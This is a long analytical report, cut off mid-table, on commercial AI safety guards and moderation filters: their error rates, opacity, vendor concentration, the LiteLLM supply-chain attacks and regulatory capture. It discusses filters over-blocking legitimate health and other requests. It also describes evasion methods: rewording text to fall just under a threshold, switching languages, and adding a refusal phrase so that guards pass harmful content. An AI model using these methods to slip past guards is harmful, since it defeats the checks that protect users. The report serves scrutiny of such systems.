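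Guard scores also vary by language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that guards scored highest in English and that those scores did not carry over to African languages. But in *TRACE* (2026), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 17 of 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The amount of training data in a language probably matters more than whether the language is English. A clinic with many Somali-speaking patients would learn very little from testing a guard in English.

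In a much larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries in 2024 to five commercial services that detect hate speech. The table gives some of their results for long, explicitly hateful comments and for short, partly machine-written statements that only imply hate.

| Service | Test material | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
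|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | Explicit | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Amazon Comprehend | Implied | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | Explicit | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Perspective (also Google) | Implied | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The share of hateful texts that Amazon's service missed rose from one in twelve to more than half when the hate was less obvious. Google's two products made opposite mistakes.

Some of these mistakes came from treating the name of a group as a sign of hate. One test used 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half not. Google's service flagged 385, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements. The services also tended to flag statements that argued against hate speech. The services have probably changed since 2024, and the newer guards are different products, but a company that filters a chatbot could easily inherit this problem.

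### Why there is no single error rate

Vendors disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes it hard to say how often any of them is wrong. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven AI systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, with the same wording for each group. The French company Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave them 0.417.

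Products that give different scores can still make the same decision, because each has its own cut-off. But their scores also differed on sentences that weren't hostile. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them zero. People can reasonably disagree about whether praise for an extremist group is hate speech. A customer who picks a moderation service is also choosing a position on that question, probably without knowing it.

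Tests of guards have the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide the right answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared several automated safety judges on the same material. Llama Guard and another guard, WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other pairs scored only 0.47 or 0.48. The judges mostly agreed on overall trends, so they are more useful for ranking systems than for settling one patient's complaint. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, also finds that safety policies are inconsistent between guards and between the datasets used to test them.

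A guard's results also depend heavily on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 real policies, in fields such as law, finance and cybersecurity. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 80% of the violations in cybersecurity but only 53% in finance, 33% in law and 27% in a set based on the EU's AI Act. These results are consistent with AWS's advertised "up to 88%", which is only an upper limit. ShieldGemma, which did well on medical questions, caught at most 1% of the violations in finance.

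That comparison is partly unfair, because a filter for hate, violence and sexual content shouldn't be expected to catch insider trading. Some of the researchers also belong to Virtue AI, a guard vendor, which would benefit if buyers decided general-purpose guards weren't good enough. Still, *Safety-Flag* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general AI models did, but they could miss more harm outside the categories their documentation covers.

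The clinic therefore needs error rates for its own patients, and over-blocking is much easier to measure than under-blocking. To estimate over-blocking, it can run the guard in a mode that only reports, then have a nurse review the flagged messages. To estimate under-blocking, the nurse would have to search the messages that weren't flagged. In the million requests above, the guard let through 989,060 messages, of which 50 were harmful, so the nurse would have to read almost 20,000 on average to find each one. The clinic could instead plant harmful messages and count how many the guard catches, but the result would depend on which messages it thought to plant.

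Even a company with full access to its own filters can find them inadequate. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" Anthropic thinks more capable models require. This is more believable than a company advertising its filters, because Anthropic is giving up revenue. But the quoted explanation doesn't include what the standard is, how far the classifiers fell short, or whether they missed too much harmful use or blocked too much legitimate use, so customers have to trust Anthropic to know when the filters are good enough.

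### Six things a vendor can hide

People often complain that AI filters are opaque, which can mean that vendors hide any of several things. Outsiders can discover some of these by testing the filter but have no way to discover others.

| What can stay hidden | What current vendors disclose | Can a tester work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | OpenAI, Google and AWS publish their categories; Anthropic describes its written rules in outline | Roughly |
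| The threshold | OpenAI and Google Cloud return scores; AWS and Lakera use named levels; Anthropic returns a category | Often |
| The training data | OpenAI and Anthropic describe the kinds of data they use, not the examples | Hardly at all |
| The error rates | AWS and Lakera advertise selected figures; Anthropic reported how much its biology fallbacks fell | Yes, with enough queries |
| The fact that a block occurred | AWS, Google and Anthropic tell the customer, who decides what to tell the user | Sometimes |
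| Who ordered the block | Usually nothing | No |

Outsiders can work out a filter's threshold by comparing its scores with its decisions, but only if the product returns scores. Fasching and Lelkes used this method to find that Mistral's service flagged text scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flagged text scoring above about 0.40, although neither company had documented much about its threshold. Kang and colleagues couldn't do the same with Amazon's and Microsoft's guards, which gave them only the decision.

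Even published scores are hard to compare. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert Microsoft's eight levels, Model Armor's four and Lakera's five labels to a common scale to compare them with OpenAI's decimal scores. A product can also change after the test. Hartmann and colleagues found that three of the five developers they studied didn't disclose the date of the model they were selling, so outsiders couldn't be sure that an earlier audit still applied to the current product.

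A vendor may be unable to explain its guard's decisions even if it wants to. Wu and colleagues had 18 guards pick out the words that justified each decision. The best guard scored between 12% and 15% on a measure of how well its chosen words matched the reference answer. Its decisions were usually right, but the words it picked out would have been little help to a patient who wanted to appeal.

Open-weight guards are the easiest to check. Anyone can download Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard and test it for weeks without asking permission, which is one reason academic studies rely on them so much. Testing hosted services is slower and depends on the vendor's cooperation. Some services in the 2024 audit accepted only one query a second, and part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests.

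Contracts can also restrict testing. Software companies have long used DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results and are named after a computer scientist whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. The large cloud providers have mostly moved away from them. For some years, AWS and Google Cloud have let customers publish results if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let the provider test their products in return. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures, which would cover an attempt to evade a guard but probably not a count of its false alarms. Researchers have published tests that include guards from AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Lakera, so outside testing is possible in practice. But a smaller vendor can still ban publication in a private contract. If a hospital bound by that contract got bad results, it couldn't share them,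 and outsiders wouldn't know about them.

Testing cannot reveal who ordered a block. If a hospital group's chatbot started refusing questions about a nurses' strike, the refusals would look the same whether the vendor had written the rule on its own initiative or at the request of the hospital's managers or a government official.

### Secret block lists in American libraries

Libraries faced a similar problem twenty-five years ago. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required libraries and schools to filter their internet access to receive certain federal subsidies. Private companies supplied the filters, treated their block lists as trade secrets, and usually encrypted them. Librarians could choose which categories to block but couldn't see the list of sites in each one.

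The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health policy organisation, published a study in December 2002 of how these filters affected access to health information. The researchers searched for health topics and pornography, then checked which of the sites they found were blocked at different filter settings.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
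| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked slightly more pornography than the loosest, but about seventeen times as many health sites. A library that chose the strictest setting to be safe had no easy way to know that this was a very bad choice. Results for some subjects were worse than the averages. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms" and "safe sex".

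In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because a librarian could unblock a site when an adult asked. That remedy works for someone who sees a notice that the filter has blocked the site. It would do much less for a patient whose chatbot replies that it can't help with that today, because the patient might not know that a filter was involved.

Researchers who wanted to read the lists had to break the encryption, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions that last three years. One of the first, granted in 2000, let people access the lists of websites that filtering software blocked. The Librarian renewed it in 2003 but excluded the lists in security software and spam filters. It lapsed in 2006 after its supporters offered little new evidence that anyone needed it. While the exemption was in force, researchers could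 break the encryption but couldn't lawfully give their tools to others.

An exemption like that would help less with an AI guard, which is a classifier whose numbers mean little to a human reader rather than a list that can be decrypted. A hosted guard also never leaves the vendor's servers, so researchers mostly have to test from the outside, as Kaiser's did. The 2003 exclusion still matters for anyone drafting a new right to study guards, because many guard vendors are security companies and could claim that a product that blocks both prompt injection and questions about abortion is security software.

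### Shared fingerprints of terrorist content

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database that is more secret than the library lists. It stores hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash, and the others can use it to find copies on their own services. Each company decides whether to remove a match. The same companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and it took over the project.

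The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised such arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). Douek accepts that companies sometimes need to cooperate, especially when small platforms lack the resources to find terrorist videos on their own. But cooperation lets a few large companies set the limits of speech for everyone else, and an error in the shared database can spread to every company that uses it. Outsiders can't inspect the database to check whether its entries belong there. A person whose video disappears from one site may not know that another company made the original judgement, and so may not know where to appeal.

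Companies also use shared hashes to find images of child sexual abuse, but Douek's criticism is weaker there because the law defines these images fairly clearly and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to post them. What counts as terrorist content is much more disputed. A film of an execution can be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another, and the hash is the same in both.

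The forum has since published figures on the kinds of material in the database without releasing the material itself. Outsiders can use those figures to see how many entries the companies classified as, say, recruitment, but not to check whether the classifications were right.

A guard vendor that gives all its customers the same hidden rule creates a similar problem, but its mistakes are harder to trace. Because a hash either matches a file or doesn't, someone with access to the hash database could find the bad entry and delete it. There may be no single entry to delete when a classifier wrongly blocks a question about methotrexate.

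### What secrecy protects

Vendors have a good reason to keep some things secret. A scammer who knows that a guard blocks at 0.5 can reword a message until it scores 0.49. Someone with the training examples can look for content the examples don't cover. A library filter's block list could also be used as a directory of pornography. A terrorist group with the hash database could check whether a video would match before uploading it.

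An attacker with a copy of a classifier can search for its weaknesses in private. Cryptographers would object to keeping the classifier secret, since they hold that a system should be safe even when the enemy knows how it works. But that principle relies on a key that the owner can keep secret and replace, and a classifier has no key and has weaknesses throughout. Publishers of open-weight guards accept this risk so that everyone can inspect and improve the product, but a company guarding against biological weapons could reasonably decide to keep its classifier private.

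The case for secrecy is strongest where getting past the filter even once could be catastrophic, and weakest for something like the clinic's dose rule, since no patient gains by getting a wrong dose past it. For dangerous subjects, vendors have good reason to hide the training examples, the exact threshold and the detailed wording of the rules, but not the general categories. People who keep running into a filter can work those out anyway, and a buyer needs to know them before signing a contract.

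Error rates are a harder case. If a vendor publishes that its guard misses twice as much harm in one language as in another, some attackers will switch languages. But an attacker can discover the difference in a few dozen attempts, whereas a clinic would need a proper study. Over-blocking rates are little use to attackers, so a vendor has little excuse for withholding them, including those for individual languages and dialects. Permanently withholding miss rates mostly protects the vendor from its customers' scrutiny, but it could reasonably delay disclosing a newly discovered detection gap until it has had time to fix the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

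Hiding a block from the user is occasionally justified. American banks, for instance, are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them for suspicious transactions, because a warning could ruin an investigation. But an ordinary refusal involves no investigation, and attackers can usually recognise a refusal, so a silent block mostly fools honest users. Anthropic made its hidden Fable 5 safeguard visible after criticism, which suggests that secrecy wasn't essential there either.

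The security argument hardly applies to disclosing who ordered a block. Knowing that a ministry asked a vendor to block questions about a strike doesn't help anyone write a prompt that gets past the filter. A court might have to seal an order temporarily to protect a police operation, but it can set an end date.

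## Concentration, shared failures and market power

People who worry about "concentration" in this market often mean that one failure can affect many customers at once. If four hundred clinics rent the same guard, a hidden mistake in it affects all their patients on the same day. They may also mean that customers have too few sellers to choose from, or that one company sells both the model and the guard that is supposed to check it.

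Market concentration and shared failures can occur separately. If a hundred vendors all resold Meta's free Llama Guard, customers would have many sellers to choose from but only one filter. Three vendors that each trained a classifier on their own data would form a much more concentrated market with fewer shared mistakes. A competition authority that only counted companies would misjudge both cases.

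### Who owns the guards

Large security companies have been buying small guard and gateway companies since 2025.

| Buyer | What it bought | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey, a gateway | The gateway in its Prisma AIRS security suite |
| Check Point | Lakera, a guard | Now called Check Point AI Guardrails |
| F5 | CalypsoAI, a guard | Now called F5 AI Guardrails |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security, a guard | Part of its Singularity platform |
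| Fortinet | Virtue AI, a guard vendor | Bought in August 2026 |

Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced on May 29 that it had completed the Portkey deal. It argues that customers now have to choose between a patchwork of single-purpose products and an older platform that is always catching up. A clinic with one IT person would recognise this problem, although Palo Alto Networks is describing it to sell its own product. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reports Fortinet's purchase of Virtue AI. Fortinet also sells its own AI gateway, and in October it announced a cloud version for customers who already have its firewalls. A small vendor would find it hard to compete with a guard sold as a firewall add-on.

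The Agent Security Index lists 17 tools under firewalls and guardrails, and only three of them are independent. One of those three, Vigil, has had no new code since January 2024. Six of the 17 are labeled "acquired or parent-owned". The other eight don't have that label, but they include guards that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare built themselves, guards from Akamai and Fortinet, and free toolkits from Nvidia and Meta. The market looks healthier across the whole index, where parent companies own only 28 of 102 tools and 42 are open source, but that total includes logging, identity and attack-testing tools.

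Buyers can still choose among seventeen guards with at least a dozen owners, which is far more choice than buyers of advanced chips have. But independent guard companies seem to be disappearing. Open-source tools are only a partial substitute, since someone has to keep updating them as attackers invent new methods. Development of LLM Guard, an open-source scanner in the index that had also come under a parent company, stopped in July 2026.

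Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects this consolidation to continue. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, he says that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" and that gateways and model providers' own guardrails will absorb it. He compares the market to early fraud detection, where banks bought separate tools for each signal until they realised they needed one system to decide on each transaction. He expects the lasting product to be the one that decides what an agent may do and identifies whom the agent is acting for.

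Customers can also have many vendors to choose from that are all subject to the same government. Hirst's *The odd one out* reports that thirteen of the fourteen example vendors in a May 2026 overview of AI gateways by the research firm Gartner are American. The fourteenth is Tyk, the British company Hirst works for. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal demand can make American companies hand over data wherever they store it, so a hospital in Lyon gains no protection from such demands by switching from one American gateway to another. Hirst has an interest in this argument, but concedes that a London head office matters less than whether the customer can run the gateway on its own machines.

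### How a better system can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

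In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose a large pool contains one outstanding candidate. In this made-up example, the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time, while a recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time. This table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

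| The firm uses | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 40% | 49% |
| Its own recruiter | 39% | 42% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring her. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 42% chance. When the algorithm overlooks her, it usually does so for both firms, whereas a second recruiter would judge her independently. Neither firm has a reason to consider this when deciding what to buy.

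The loss is small in this example. In the table above, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and one to use its recruiter, which finds the outstanding candidate 88% of the time instead of 80%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper) proves a limit on the loss for a large family of similar markets, with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice. When every firm acts in its own interest, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement.

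Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring, but losing half would still be a lot. Their proof also requires that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is large enough. AI filters may not meet this condition, since some treat the same harmless request very differently depending on the dialect it is written in.

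The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to guards, because clinics don't compete for messages, so one clinic's choice of guard doesn't hurt another. A shared guard harms patients, who lose the chance to get a different result at another clinic.

### Ten services and one filter

Suppose ten services each wrongly block 2% of legitimate users. The table shows what happens to a million people who try all ten.

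| | Ten independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People blocked at least once | about 183,000 | 20,000 |
| People blocked by all ten | almost certainly none | 20,000 |

With independent filters, the chance that all ten services block the same person is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000. With a shared filter, it is 2%. Both columns have the same number of mistakes, and any service that measured its own error rate would get 2% either way. The shared filter affects far fewer people, but it shuts 20,000 of them out of all ten services. Someone who needs an answer about a medicine is much worse off if every service blocks them than if only one does.

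A second filter could help a great deal, but the benefit depends almost entirely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If five of the services used one filter and five used the other, and the filters' mistakes were independent, all ten services would wrongly block only 400 people in a million. If the second filter wrongly blocked half the people whom the first one wrongly blocked, the number would be 10,000.

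*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models all fail the same person. If a model trained on one random sample of data fails a particular person with probability *q*, then *k* models, each trained on its own independent sample, all fail her with probability *q* to the power *k*. But vendors often train on the same public datasets, in which case this formula may not hold.

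The clearest case is a small group of people who are missing from the data. Suppose 1 in 10,000 examples comes from patients who write in a particular way. A dataset of 10,000 random examples has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a dataset five times as large has about a 0.7% chance. Every vendor that trains on a dataset without these patients may fail them. Retraining with a different random starting point helps when a mistake came from chance events during training, but it won't help here because the data contains no information about the group. A vendor could therefore sell ten guards that seem different and have excellent overall accuracy, but that all turn away the same patients.

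### How much AI systems' mistakes overlap

The best evidence on shared failures comes from studying AI models in general rather than guards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

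Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them. If a clinic buys its model and its guard from different companies, the two may still share more errors than the clinic expects.

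Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all employers used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interviews. With twenty employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, compared with about 0.3% if each employer picked applicants at random. Using different models therefore left out far fewer people than sharing one model, but far more than independent choices would have. Some of those left out were presumably unsuitable, and good judges should agree on rejecting them.

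If the errors of *N* systems have an average correlation of *r*, the systems are equivalent to about *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model make forecasts together and found a correlation of about 0.68, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent systems. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

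Using models from different developers may not reduce shared failures much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they are wrong by the same amount without having copied anything. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models will also agree more than chance predicts because some questions are harder than others. Any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected.

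The evidence on guards is thinner and more mixed. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) traces one shared weakness to two training datasets, in which answers to harmful requests are almost always labelled "harmless" if they contain a refusal. A guard can learn from this that a phrase like "I can't help with that" makes an answer safe, even if harmful instructions follow it. The paper reports testing nine guards from six families for this weakness. An attacker who got past one guard by adding a refusal could reasonably try the same method on the others.

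Other weaknesses differ between guards. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards on long texts and sorted them into five groups. Some failed completely, some missed harmful material in the middle of the text, and two held up well. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards on requests that came with retrieved documents. It found that Llama Guard 4 was the least reliable on harmful requests and the most stable on harmless ones, while two of OpenAI's open-weight models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Two such guards might compensate for each other's weaknesses. Neither paper shows how often two commercial guards wrongly block the same person, which is the figure needed for the ten-service example.

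### Selling the model and the check

Amazon, Google and OpenAI supply both models and guards. Each block costs such a company some revenue, and a guard that often caught the company's own model giving bad advice would hurt that model's reputation. Amazon's guard also works with rivals' models, so it could be stricter with those. OpenAI offers its moderation service for free, which customers like but independent vendors can't easily match. There doesn't seem to be any published test of whether these guards are more lenient with their owners' models, so for now these incentives justify investigation but don't establish bias.

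The conflict would matter even if everyone at the company were scrupulous. Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that the grading models overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. If the clinic's model wrongly says that people take methotrexate every day, a guard that is a smaller version of the same model may make the same error and approve the answer.

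Suppose the model gives 1,000 wrong answers. An independent guard that catches 80% of them would let 200 reach patients. A guard that made the same mistake as the model in 600 of those cases would pass all 600. If it caught 80% of the other 400, a total of 680 wrong answers would reach patients. Both guards would cost the clinic the same, and it could not tell from a brochure which was which.

A model provider's own guard is worth having because the provider knows its model's weaknesses better than an outsider does and has a reputation to protect, as Anthropic's pause on new releases suggests. But the clinic should count that guard as part of the model and get its second opinion from someone else.

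The mergers haven't created much of this conflict so far, because Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and F5 are security companies, not leading model developers. Care expects model providers to absorb part of the guard business, which would create more of it. Security companies have a different conflict. F5 publishes security rankings of models and also sells the guard meant to protect them, so alarming results are good for its business.

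### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, the open-source gateway from the clinic example, had over 95 million downloads in a month, according to Trend Micro (2026). On March 24, 2026, attackers used it to steal passwords and keys from the organisations that installed it.

The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, another company's program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy and always installed the latest version. Five days earlier, a group called TeamPCP had taken over Trivy's release process with access left over from an older break-in. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Trivy's owner had replaced the stolen credentials after that break-in, but not all at once, so the attackers may have captured some of the new ones.

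The attackers then published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. The first ran its malicious code when someone started the gateway. The second, published thirteen minutes later, ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. The code looked for secrets including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It also collected keys for AI models. A gateway is an unusually good place to find those because it holds a key for every model provider its owner uses, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the makers of a rival gateway, points out.

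An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, discovered malware in LiteLLM because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that the company hadn't deliberately installed LiteLLM on that machine and that a code editor plug-in had installed it.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted downloads in PyPI's public logs, while PyPI gave its own figures in its *Incident Report* (2026). The security company CloudSEK later published a list of exposed organisations, which SecurityWeek covered in *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, and SOCRadar examined the underlying records.

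| Measure | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| How long the bad versions were available | About 40 minutes | LiteLLM |
| | 46 minutes | FutureSearch |
| | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| Downloads of the bad versions | 46,996 | FutureSearch |
| | Over 119,000 | PyPI |
| Organisations exposed | Over 2,500 | CloudSEK |
| | 2,188, of which 103 did not appear until March 24 | SOCRadar |

The two download counts differ mainly because FutureSearch and PyPI give different durations for the attack. The download rates are similar, at about 1,000 a minute for FutureSearch's count and about 800 for PyPI's. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

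The figure of 2,500 organisations is more misleading. CloudSEK warned that it described possible exposure and did not prove that attackers had broken into every organisation on the list. SOCRadar then found that 95% of the organisations in its records had appeared there before the poisoned LiteLLM versions existed, so Trivy had probably exposed them. Yet *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, gives 2,500 as the number of organisations affected and omits both caveats. A regulator that relied on the database would blame the gateway for roughly twenty times as many cases as it should.

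One confirmed victim was Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed company and user data.

After an earlier compromise, LiteLLM hired investigators and rebuilt its release system, but it was compromised again seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how this happened. In May an employee accidentally published a master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October someone used it to steal an access token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The attacker used two engineers' stolen tokens to approve the malicious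 release.

The poisoned LiteLLM release was available on PyPI for nearly two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within a few hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe in March, but in October the attacker poisoned that image too.

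An organisation that runs LiteLLM on its own servers keeps its prompts away from LiteLLM's developers, but it still trusts them every time it installs an update. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the poisoned March versions. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any version less than three days old, so that others have time to discover problems first. This is sensible for ordinary updates but delays urgent ones. If a medicines regulator wanted a new methotrexate rule in every clinic by evening, clinics would have to skip the cooldown, and they would then also accept an attacker's update immediately.

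### An outage without an attacker

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 began with a routine change to database permissions. According to Cloudflare, the change doubled the size of a file that its bot detector uses to tell people from software. Cloudflare's systems copied the file to machines across its network every few minutes, and the program that read it crashed because the file exceeded the program's size limit. Visitors to many unrelated websites got error messages for about three hours, and Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack.

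Some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older system that didn't crash but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots blocked real people. A shared guard could also either crash or keep running and return wrong scores. A clinic's fail-open setting lets requests through if the guard stops responding, but it wouldn't help if the guard returned wrong scores, because the guard would appear to be working.

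A clinic whose guard fails can send patients to a nearby clinic, unless that clinic uses the same vendor and its guard has failed too. Clinics that share a vendor therefore need to arrange a backup in advance, even if it is only a telephone number.

### The case for scale

The clearest advantage of large vendors is that they see more attacks. Suppose one message in a million contains a new kind of prompt injection. A clinic that handles 10,000 messages a month would encounter it about once every eight years. A vendor serving 400 of these clinics would encounter it about four times a month, and could protect all of them after the first attack.

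Larger vendors also have an advantage in staffing. When LiteLLM discovered the October attack, it got the poisoned version frozen on PyPI in under half an hour, but the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because, as Wang explains, the company had to wake the people with access. A large security company has somebody on duty all night. It can probably also keep a release rule that slows its engineers down. Most clinics couldn't do either themselves, so breaking the market into hundreds of tiny vendors would be a poor way to make them safer.

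Size doesn't guarantee competence. Cloudflare has excellent engineers, but a bad file still caused a lot of trouble because the company is so large. A large vendor can limit the damage by sending each update to a few customers first and checking for problems before sending it to the rest, though this slows updates somewhat.

Vendors can also get much of the benefit of scale without sharing a filter. PyPI collects malware reports from outside researchers and users, and gives extra weight to reporters with a good record. When attackers poisoned the telnyx package soon after LiteLLM, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. Guard vendors could exchange reports of new attacks in the same way and still train separate classifiers, so that a patient wrongly blocked by one vendor's classifier would have a reasonable chance of getting through another vendor's. Training separate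 classifiers would duplicate work, and customers would have to pay for it.

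## Regulatory capture and government pressure on vendors

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A law that required every clinic to put a guard in front of its chatbot would protect some patients and make guard vendors a lot of money. Lobbying by the vendors wouldn't by itself prove capture, though many people would call it that. Officials can also press a vendor to block something that no law forbids. There is little evidence so far that guard vendors have captured a regulator, and much better evidence that governments push private companies to filter speech.

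### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971. He argued that regulation is acquired by the industry it governs and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade, and weight limits on lorries. He recommended finding a law's true purpose by looking at who gained from it.

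The trouble is that somebody gains from almost any rule. Seat-belt laws are good for companies that make seat belts. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for three kinds of evidence:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

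Suppose a health ministry planned to have pharmacists check every answer about doses in the clinics, and trials showed that pharmacists caught more errors than guards at a similar cost. If vendors then persuaded the ministry to require guards instead, that would be good evidence of capture. If the ministry's own doctors had asked for guards because there weren't enough pharmacists, it would not be capture, even though the vendors would make the same profit.

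The test is demanding because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, a claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases, but they think false accusations are the bigger problem. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of railway regulation because the regulator would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it only shows that Olney expected capture.

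People who lose a fight over a rule also have a reason to describe the winner's influence as regulatory capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they defined capture the same way, and groups that hadn't got what they wanted were more likely to say it had.

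Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. They use "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules weakened. A vendor that persuaded a regulator not to publish guards' error rates might be an example.

### Four routes for a guard vendor

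| Route | How it might work | What would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
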